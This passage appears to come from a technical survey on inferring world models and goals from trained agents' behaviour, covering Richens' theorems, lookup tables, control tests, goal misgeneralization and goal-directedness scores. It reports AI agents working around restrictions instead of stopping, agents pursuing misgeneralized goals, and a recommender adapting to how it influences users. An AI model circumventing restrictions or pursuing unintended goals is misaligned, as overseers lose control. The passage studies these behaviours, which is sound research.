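The guarantee doesn't hold for agents that fail completely at some goals, as real agents do. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, but the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell with depth at about the rate in the formula. So the method may work in cases the proof doesn't cover, though an environment with 20 states is very small.

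The two theorems also differ in what they recover. If two variables always change at the same moment, transition probabilities show how often each pair of values occurs, but not which variable causes the other. An agent can therefore achieve every goal in an unchanged environment without knowing the direction of causation, but it would need to know it to cope with some shifts. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

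*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random. For these agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent's choices would reveal nothing if it chose between two bets by tossing a coin. For a fixed failure rate, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The algorithm can give the agent a choice between an event happening once and it failing to happen several times in a row. If the agent prefers three failures to one occurrence, but prefers one occurrence to four failures, then the event's probability P satisfies P < (1 − P)³ and P ≥ (1 − P)⁴. This places P between about 0.276 and 0.318.

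In the extension to agents that cannot see the whole state, an optimal agent's policy must encode the true transition probabilities even if all states look identical. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make the required attempts. Only its first action, which chooses between the bets, depends on knowledge of the world. The agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so, because the goals refer to real states and not to observations. If the goals referred to observations, the result would fail in such a world, and it might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The theorem therefore seems to be more a consequence of asking the agent to place well-informed bets than a discovery about skilled action.

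### The agent structure problem and the lookup table

The theorems from machine learning show how to decode a model from an agent's decisions. They do not identify a part of the agent that contains the model, or show that the agent uses it. The agent structure problem is the further question of whether something that behaves like an agent also has the inner parts of one. Researchers usually take these parts to be a model of the world, a process that searches for plans, and a representation of what the agent values.

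John Wentworth posed a version of the problem in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022). He hoped to show that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. In the discussion, Flint suggested several systems that might meet this condition without having either part. For example, a virus can leave a whole population coughing, and a computer can run a prepared attack that takes over other machines. Another commenter replied that neither is robust, since people develop immunity and engineers fix the flaw that the attack exploits. Wentworth said he had meant robustness to be part of the problem from the start.

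Flint also questioned whether modelling and planning have to be separate. He described a program that starts with a plan and repeatedly samples possible world models. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, with larger adjustments for models that score higher. He argued that this would converge on the same plan as an agent that first worked out its beliefs and then planned, yet a search of the computer's memory would not find a model that represented the program's overall beliefs. He thought it would be more interesting to prove that the most efficient version of such a program must keep modelling and planning separate.

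The most direct objection to any such theorem is the lookup table. An agent can encounter only finitely many sequences of observations in a limited time, so one could list what it would do after each. A machine that followed the list would behave identically without modelling or planning anything. With two possible observations per step, the table needs about 2 million rows for 20 steps and more than 10^30 for 100 steps.

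One reply is to consider only systems with short descriptions, which rules out a table this large. Another is to look at how the table was made, since it is hard to see how anyone could fill in the right rows without running something like an agent. Like Wright's appeal to history, this reply has the drawback for an engineer that it places the agent's structure in the system's past rather than in the system. A third reply is to keep enlarging the world until the table has too few rows to cover it.

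### A proof that robust machines need loops

Researchers at Dovetail turned the last reply into a proof. They consider a series of finite environments, each containing all the earlier ones, with a growing set of goals. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its probabilities of success over every combination of starting state and goal. One policy is more robust than another if its performance grows faster as the environments get larger.

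Suppose the environments are separate square rooms, each larger than the last, and each goal is to reach some square in the same room. A 10-by-10 room has 10,000 combinations of start and goal. A policy that always moves right succeeds in the 550 where the goal is in the same row as the start and not to its left. In a 100-by-100 room it succeeds in 505,000 of 100 million. A table that listed the correct move for every situation in rooms up to 10 by 10 would always succeed in those rooms, but in the 100-by-100 room it would have to use some default move and would succeed about 0.5 per cent of the time.

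The proof also assumes that the policy is a finite machine that reads the goal and the history so far as a string of symbols. Each symbol moves the machine from one internal state to another, and its final state determines the action. A lookup table is a policy that lists an action for each of finitely many strings and takes one default action for all others.

1. A finite table mentions only finitely many combinations of start and goal. Together they can add at most some constant c to its performance, however large the environment becomes.
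2. In every other case the table never applies, because each string includes the start and the goal. The policy takes its default action throughout, so it does exactly as well as a constant policy that always takes that action.
3. The table's performance is therefore at most c plus that of the constant policy, and it cannot grow at a faster rate. Any policy that is more robust than every constant policy is not a lookup table.
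4. If a policy is not a lookup table, at least two actions must each be its response to infinitely many strings. Otherwise a single action would cover all but finitely many strings, and the policy would be a table with that action as its default.
5. Infinitely many strings must include some with more symbols than the machine has states. While reading such a string, the machine has to return to a state it has already been in, which means that it goes round a loop.
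6. This is true for each of the two actions, so the machine has a loop that supports one action and a loop that supports the other.

A lookup table also has a loop, in which it ignores the rest of a long string before taking its default action. The robust machine differs in having a second loop. In the square rooms, this loop could come from comparing two written coordinates digit by digit, which takes the same few states whether the numbers have two digits or two hundred. The machine would then be using a pattern that holds across cases, instead of treating each case separately as the table does.

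Having two distinct loops is a weak condition, however. A machine that takes one action after strings of even length and another after strings of odd length just alternates between two states. It meets the condition only because one can trace the same circuit from either state. Such a machine cannot achieve anything, so the loops are necessary for robustness but far from sufficient. The Dovetail researchers regard them as a long way from the structure of an agent.

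The premise can also fail for a policy that always reaches its goal. In rooms that are corridors one square wide, always moving right succeeds in slightly more than half of all cases. The perfect policy does about twice as well, but the performance of both policies grows at the same rate, so the theorem does not apply to the perfect one. A trained network with a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a large enough table could reproduce all of its behaviour. The Dovetail result does derive a feature of the mechanism itself, but only because it assumes a finite machine.

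### A model is not a goal

Recovering an agent's model, even completely, would not establish its goals. Richens and colleagues present their result as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model, and their algorithm recovers a model from a policy and its goals. The investigator supplies the goal with each query, so the algorithm cannot reveal what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it one. They also state that their theorem does not show what the agent uses the model for, or whether it plans with it.

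This is the information missing in the case of the simulated mouse. A network that runs to the cheese and one that runs to the corner could encode equally accurate maps of the maze. An investigator who recovered both maps would know what each network could do but still couldn't tell where it would go.

A mistaken assumption about an agent's goal can distort the world model inferred from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm recovers an agent's world model, even a false one, if the agent performs well by that model's standard. An investigator who applied this reasoning to a mouse that runs to the corner, and assumed it wanted the cheese, would naturally conclude that it expects to find cheese there. But the mouse may want to reach the corner itself. A thermostat presents the same ambiguity, because its behaviour depends on both its dial setting and its thermometer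 reading. To separate the two explanations of the mouse's behaviour, the investigator would have to put the cheese in plain view away from the corner and see whether the mouse still runs to the corner.

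## Disturbing trained systems to find what they aim at

Powers's perceptual control theory includes a procedure for finding out what an organism or machine is keeping steady, called the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter

1. guesses which variable the system controls,
2. disturbs that variable,
3. works out how far it would move if nothing resisted, and
4. compares this prediction with how far it actually moves.

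If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong and the experimenter tries another. If it moves much less, the system is probably controlling it, or something closely tied to it. According to *Ensoul* (2023), a paper on designing low-power artificial systems, the procedure is the same for natural and artificial systems. *Living Control Systems* maintains that disturbing a variable is the only way to identify it as controlled. In one of its examples, the knee jerk, the blow from the doctor's hammer stretches a thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts to undo the stretch. The resulting kick looks like a simple response to the hammer.

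### Measuring the resistance

Marken (2014), in *Nature of Control*, an online demonstration, measures control by

stability = expected variation / observed variation,

where the expected variation is how much the variable would have varied if the system had done nothing. A stability of 1 means no control.

Suppose the idealized room gains or loses a random amount of heat at each step, with a variance of 1. If nothing responds to the temperature, its variance after 100 steps is 100. A thermostat with k = 0.1 multiplies the existing variance by 0.9², or 0.81, before each new random amount arrives, so the variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The thermostat's stability is therefore about 19, while the timer's is 1.

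The prediction must include passive forces. A leak that removes 5 per cent of the error per step keeps the variance down to about 10.3 without a thermostat. If the prediction omits the leak, a room with no thermostat gets a stability score of nearly 10. If the prediction includes it, the same room scores 1, and adding a thermostat raises the score to about 2.8. A marble in a bowl also scores 1 if the bowl counts as part of the surroundings. The test can exclude the marble, which Flint's definition includes, but only after the analyst has decided which forces belong to the system.

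Stability can also reveal control when the target value is unknown. In Marken's demonstration, a visitor uses a mouse to hold a cursor under a target while an invisible disturbance pushes the cursor. If the visitor decides to hold it an inch to the right instead, its average distance from the target is large, but its stability is still high. A skilled visitor's mouse movements correlate at about −0.99 with the invisible disturbance and hardly at all with the visible cursor. Someone who searched a record of the session for the best predictor of the visitor's actions would therefore pick out the disturbance and overlook the controlled variable, the cursor's position.

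In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* (2017), Parker, Tyson and colleagues asked 20 adults to keep a cursor level with a target that moved unpredictably up and down. Each person did 30 one-minute runs in one session and 15 more at least a week later. The researchers fitted a model to each person's first 15 runs by adjusting the distance the person aimed to keep between cursor and target, their reaction delay, the strength of their corrections and the damping. A person's own model predicted their later movements significantly better than other people's models did. The fitted values were also consistent across sessions, with reliability coefficients of 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that a target value inferred from behaviour can be a stable characteristic of a person. But the participants already knew what to aim at, so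 the experiment did not test whether the method can discover an unknown goal.

People are bad at identifying a system's goal by eye. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed viewers a video of two people holding pens in the loops of a knotted pair of rubber bands. One moved his pen about, and the other had been told to keep the knot over a dot. None of the roughly 100 viewers in the first study identified this goal, and only 26 of 203 did in the second. Many thought the second person was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. Telling viewers to watch the knot made little difference. Of those viewers, 5 of 40 identified the goal, compared with 4 of 39 who were told to watch the pen. The video contained the necessary evidence, because the first person's pen was disturbing the knot throughout. But most viewers lacked the right guess about the goal and a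 prediction of where the knot would have gone if nobody had resisted.

Even a successful test covers only one variable during one task. As *Ensoul* points out, the test does not show what else the system could control, how to change its target value, or what would make it switch to controlling something else.

### Changing what actions do

The test for the controlled variable disturbs states. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes changing how a system's actions affect the world. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy to such a change.

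In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Changing either probability can change the best choice.

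| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Pushing the mouse once, after it has chosen, changes only a state. The changes in the table apply to every trial, and the mouse must be able to learn about them, for example by trying many times. If it switches from right to left after learning about a change, it was choosing right because of what that choice led to.

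The method can also distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenters make the mouse's chance of cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

A ball rolling downhill responds to the slope where it is, regardless of where that slope leads. Reshaping the ground beneath it changes its path, which might look like adaptation. But if someone digs a pit farther down, so that the ball's path no longer leads to the bottom, the ball still sets off in the same direction. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues point out that a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

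An ordinary thermostat fails this test too. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count the thermostat combined with the process that created it. Likewise, they count the training of a network as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, whose weights no longer change. Ashby's homeostat does better than the thermostat because it searched for new settings after he reversed a connection. A finished network might also pass if it could learn the new rules during a run.

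Attributing agency to the training process, like Wright's appeal to history, is little help in predicting what the finished network will do. But the method does address which part of an optimizing system is the agent, a question Flint left open. Kenton and colleagues note that redirecting the system does not answer this question, since changing almost any variable changes the outcome.

They also apply the method to a proposal for making content-recommendation software safer. The proposal would reward the software for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. But developers commonly build such models from records of past users. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, those records would change, and so would the model and the software's policy. The combined system therefore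 adapts to how it influences people, which the proposal was supposed to prevent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals. The agents must choose optimally after every change and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to impose any relationship between a variable and its causes. These conditions are easier to approximate in a simulation than in the real world.

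### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on trained networks changed the state without changing the weights. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck.

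At least three goals fit the agent's behaviour in training: reach the coin, reach the end wall, or keep moving right. Most changes to a level do not distinguish them.

| Change to the level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the wall | If the goal is to move right | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New obstacles, coin still at the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Went to the end |
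| Coin moved elsewhere | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually went to the end |
| End wall made passable | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall | Goes through the wall | Went through in all 114 cases |

Adding new obstacles shows that the agent is robust, but an investigator could generate thousands of such levels without learning which goal it has. Moving the coin rules out reaching the coin as the goal, and making the wall passable rules out reaching the wall. A component used in training estimated future reward, and its estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall. Anyone who took those estimates as the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that it would stop there.

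An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. Without the baseline, the trained agent's result could be mistaken for partial success. The difference between the two agents could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. For a gap of 3.63 points to be twice its standard error, each agent would have to play about 1,500 levels. Putting the coin in a side passage away from the route to the end would be more efficient, because an agent that ignores it would rarely touch it there.

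Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. Agents that had learned to go to a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Other agents learned in mazes where keys were scarce and only opening chests earned reward. When keys were plentiful, these agents went out of their way to collect surplus keys.

More varied training helped. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In the mouse experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents given standard training pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese away from the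 corner. In another task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, separating the two in 1 per cent of levels was enough.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also formalizes the point about rival goals. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the intended one. Training on such levels, however many there are, gives an agent no reason to abandon the wrong goal. The paper proposes training more on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This method avoided the failure in the corner task when only 1 per cent of the original levels were distinguishing. Nobody has to guess the wrong goal in advance, which partly answers the objection that experimenters can test only the goals they have thought of. But the method needs a reliable score for the intended goal, and one version did worse than standard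 training when estimates of the best possible score were poor.

### More rivals and moving targets

Later experiments have tested many more alternatives. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. They trained 96 of these agents on two different objects in succession. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours and shapes it had never seen, in 100 mazes per pair.

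To test whether the choices formed a consistent ranking, they gave each object a score and took the probability of choosing A over B to be 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), where a and b are the scores. If A scores one point more than B, and B one more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the object chosen more often in 89.73 per cent of the other pairs, although nothing in training had required the agents to be this consistent.

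Brown and Young also found that agents continued to favour features of the first object after training on the second, so knowing an agent's latest reward is not enough to predict its choices. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the agents that preferred the yellow gem had followed colour, so an investigator can't assume that one kind of feature always matters more. A consistent ranking also doesn't prove that an agent has goals in a richer sense, since a network that only steered towards whatever looked most like its training objects could produce one.

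In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it move one step at a time towards a goal square. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but those mistakes could reflect a lack of skill. The researchers therefore also tested changes that preserved difficulty, such as rotating the grid or swapping the start and the goal, and found no significant difference in performance.

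They then used a key as a lure. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. An agent unaffected by the key and with no bias towards either route would do so in about half at most. The agent's success rate was 71.4 per cent with the key and 75.5 per cent in the same grid without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The key affected the agent's route more clearly than its success rate, so a test that recorded only success could easily have missed the effect.

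All these changes were made before the run began. In the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests, the robot policy LingBot-VA succeeded only about half as often when the target moved mid-run. The success rate doesn't show whether the policy was still aiming at the old location or had detected the move but reacted too slowly. To find out, one would have to record where the arm went and repeat the test with a slower target.

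Some policies receive the target directly. Huebotter, Lanillos and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated robot arm, with the arm's current state and the target position as inputs (*Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning*, 2025). If an experimenter changes the target input during a run and the arm follows, this shows that the network is retargetable and skilled, but it does not reveal a hidden goal, because the experimenter supplied the target.

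### A protocol for a trained agent

These experiments suggest a way to find an agent's unknown goal. Suppose a simulated mouse has learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-left corner.

1. **List the candidate goals.** They include the cheese, the corner, and moving up and left. The list should also include the possibility that the mouse is repeating memorized moves and has no goal.
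2. **Choose perturbations that separate them.** Cheese in a dead end off the route to the corner separates the cheese from the corner. Extending the maze beyond the old corner separates the corner from moving up and left. The experimenter should write down each candidate's prediction before running the test.
3. **Set baselines.** Replaying the moves from an undisturbed run shows what happens if nothing responds. An equally skilled agent that cannot see the cheese shows how often the mouse would reach it by accident. An agent trained with the cheese in many places shows the best result to expect, since some mazes may have no solution.
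4. **Disturb before and during the run.** In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), experiments on simulated running robots began with an undisturbed period in each run, which gave a baseline for the same policy. The experimenter should vary the size and timing of the disturbances, and keep the path to the target equally long where possible.
5. **Measure recovery.** The useful quantity is how far the mouse's final position shifts compared with a run in which nothing was disturbed.
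6. **Check for lack of skill.** The experimenter should count arrivals at each candidate target separately from runs in which the mouse gets stuck or runs out of time.

In an open area where the mouse has time to finish, the candidates predict the following shifts.

| Disturbance | Aiming at the cheese | Aiming at the corner | Replaying old moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the mouse 3 squares | 0 | 0 | 3 |
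| Move the cheese 6 squares | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the corner 6 squares, leaving the cheese in place | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The push alone would show only that the mouse corrects its course. If the final position shifts by 6 in some runs and 0 in others, the average would wrongly suggest that the mouse stops somewhere in between, so the experimenter should report the whole distribution. A single score of goal-directedness could hide the same difference.

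The skill check is part of the definition of goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires the agent to be robustly capable with respect to the wrong goal in the new conditions. If the mouse misses the cheese but reaches the corner as reliably as it did in training, lack of skill is a poor explanation. If it reaches neither, the test does not show which goal it had. Even a mouse that reaches the corner might have been unable to reach the cheese, so the experimenter should also place the cheese where the route is no harder than the route to the corner.

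The test also needs a threshold for failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directedness but not how low the reward must be for a case to count as goal misgeneralization. Setting the threshold in advance prevents the experimenter from choosing one that suits the result.

### Agents observed in use

In 2026, AI developers including Anthropic reported that some of their agents had worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Such reports can show that an agent got past a particular obstacle at least once, and therefore that the obstacle does not always stop it.

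Incidents in which an agent worked around a restriction are weaker evidence about what the agent was aiming at. The agent might have done so because it aimed to finish the user's task, because it aimed at whatever result its training rewarded, or because it had a habit of trying another command after an error. All three explanations predict the same workaround. Published incidents also cannot show how often agents stop at a restriction, since developers have less reason to report those cases.

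Developers could investigate what the agent aims at by restarting it from a saved copy of the situation and changing one thing at a time. For example, they could cancel the task just before the agent reaches the restriction. An agent that aims to do what the user currently wants should then stop, whereas one that aims to complete the original task should carry on.

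## Scores of goal-directedness computed from behaviour

Other scores measure how well a goal predicts what a system does, whether or not anyone disturbs the system. The idea comes from Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting things. In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will act on its beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict it.

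*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

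### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into rival hypotheses about a record of a system's inputs and outputs. A device is a rule that leads directly from what the system has observed to what it does next. An agent is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for that goal. Since there are many possible devices and many possible goals, they take a weighted average over each kind. Let D be the average probability that the devices give to the record, and A the average probability that the agents give to it. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

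P(agent | record) = A / (A + D).

Suppose there is one hypothesis of each kind. A mouse repeatedly chooses between left and right. The device hypothesis is that it turns right, and the agent hypothesis is that it goes to the cheese. Under either hypothesis, it follows its rule 90 per cent of the time. If the cheese is on the right and the mouse goes right in all ten trials, the record has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, under both hypotheses, so the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at one half. Someone then moves the cheese to the left. If the mouse goes left, the probability that it is an agent rises to 0.9, and after a second such trial to 0.99. If it keeps going right, the probability falls to 0.1 and then to 0.01.

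In this example, only the disturbance helps to distinguish an agent from a device. But a device with the rule "go left if the cheese is on the left, and right if it is on the right" makes exactly the same predictions as the agent hypothesis. The mouse's choices can't distinguish these two, so the answer depends on their starting weights.

Orseau and colleagues consider giving shorter descriptions more weight. In a general programming language this has a limited effect, because one can rewrite any agent as a device by adding a program that works out the best action for a goal. That program has a fixed length, so the device's disadvantage is limited. Penalizing devices for computing time as well would weaken this equivalence, but then almost anything might look like an agent, since the agents' planning time isn't penalized. Orseau and colleagues suggest squaring the agents' weights to compensate.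 They acknowledge that the result is a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's assumptions.

The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. Each agent has one of the balloons as its goal. The odds below are calculated from the reported probabilities.

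| What the triangle did | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The roundabout trip produced stronger evidence of agency than the direct one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it was unlikely to be an accident. The odds therefore measure how much evidence a record contains, and the record of an inefficient agent can contain more than that of an efficient one. Both the devices and the agents explain the random triangle's moves badly, and it counts as a device only because the devices explain them slightly better.

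The result also depends on which kinds of agent the analyst considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. This record overwhelmingly favoured the device hypothesis when each agent had to keep a single goal, but overwhelmingly favoured the agent hypothesis when agents could occasionally switch goals.

A triangle that moves straight ahead until it meets a wall and then turns is a device under Orseau and colleagues' method but an optimizing system under Flint's definition. The turning rule is a simple and complete explanation of the triangle's behaviour, although Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say it wants to avoid walls. Under Flint's definition, the target set is the edge of the room. From anywhere in an empty square room, the triangle will reach the edge and circle it forever. The system is fairly robust because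 the triangle returns to the edge if someone carries it back to the middle.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also ask whether a goal predicts behaviour, but they compare the goal's predictions with random guessing instead of with a set of devices. Computing their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes four steps.

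1. Choose the decisions to explain and a utility function U.
2. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, take the most random policy that achieves it (the one with the highest entropy). This assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does.
3. Within this family, which includes every level of competence, find the policy that best predicts the actual one.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess.

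In symbols, the score of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over q in the family of E_π[ Σ ( ln q(action | observation) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where the sum runs over the decisions, n is the number of available actions and E_π is the average over what the policy actually does. For a single decision, each policy in the family picks an action with probability proportional to e^(β × the action's expected utility). The number β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions, and at β = 0 it chooses at random.

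MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. A policy in the family goes towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. That policy's average log accuracy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess has a log accuracy of ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

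A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, though they mention that one could give such a policy a negative score. Dividing by ln 2 would convert the score to bits, but it would still measure how far the actions depart from chance, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure how good the outcome is.

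They prove four properties:

- Adding a constant to the utilities, or multiplying them by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln n over the decisions. A random policy scores zero, and a policy that is the only best one scores the maximum.
- The score is zero for any utility function that the decisions cannot affect.
- If the decisions are linked to a later outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the outcome.

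The last property is convenient because an investigator can find evidence of a long-term goal without looking far into the future. It also means that a high score does not distinguish an end from a means to it. Kenton and colleagues separated the two by breaking the link between the mouse's position and its chance of getting cheese, which requires an intervention.

The third property again raises the problem of the cat at the empty mousehole. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese. All policies are equally good at getting cheese there, so all score zero. The score therefore cannot distinguish a mouse that searches every corridor from one that wanders aimlessly. An experimenter could distinguish them by putting cheese in the maze.

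### Searching for an unknown goal

If the goal is unknown, one can compute the score for many utility functions and take the highest. The search has to be restricted, because any deterministic policy perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very informative. In their experiments, they considered only utility functions that depend on the state of the world.

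Those experiments used a 4-by-10 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners of the top row, a cliff between them, and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the cliff. The table compares the score for the reward the designers set with the best score the search found.

| Policy | Score for the designers' reward | Best score found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal region of one square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
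| Optimal, goal region of four squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| One action in ten is random | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Half of all actions are random | 0.2 | 2.9 |

In the first row, the search found a reward that scored lower than the one it was supposed to rediscover. The search adjusts a neural network step by step and can stop before reaching the best answer, so its result is only a lower bound on the score.

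Enlarging the goal region halved the score for the designers' reward, because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the search found a narrower goal that predicted the policy much better. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent that wanted only those. Rajcic and Søgaard regard this kind of ambiguity as a basic obstacle, because a tennis player who wants to win a match may behave identically to one who wants to win it by a certain margin. In the grid, at least, a disturbance such as putting the agent beside one of the farther goal squares would help, because an agent with the wider goal would step into that square, while one with the narrower goal would keep going.

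The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly steep for a policy that still picks the best action at least nine times out of ten. This is probably because policies in the maximum entropy family make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An agent that makes mistakes at random is as likely to make one at the edge of a cliff as anywhere else, so no policy in the family predicts its behaviour well.

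In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) avoid the search by comparing two ways of generating a policy. The first is to pick a reward function at random and find a near-optimal policy for it. The second is to pick a policy at random. The score is the probability of getting a given policy the first way divided by the probability of getting it the second way, which they estimate by training a classifier on examples of both. If the classifier gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of having been generated the first way, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Another version compares rewards spread over many states with rewards confined to a few, which are simpler goals.

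In small random environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put in one state, which policies made for a reward did less often. Xu and Rivera then tested the method on a simple taxi game. They took trained policies and, in about half of the states where a policy stayed put, replaced its action with one that moved. To their surprise, their classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, apparently because it had learned to detect how often a policy moved.

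### What language models can do and what they do

An agent that tries hard but lacks skill gets a low score on all these measures, a difficulty that Arghal and colleagues, who also examined their model's internals, faced in their grid tests. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove skill from the measure. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

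GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres. Tested separately, the model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but the towers it builds average only 16.5. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its measuring ability allows, which is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if it did as well as its measurements allowed.

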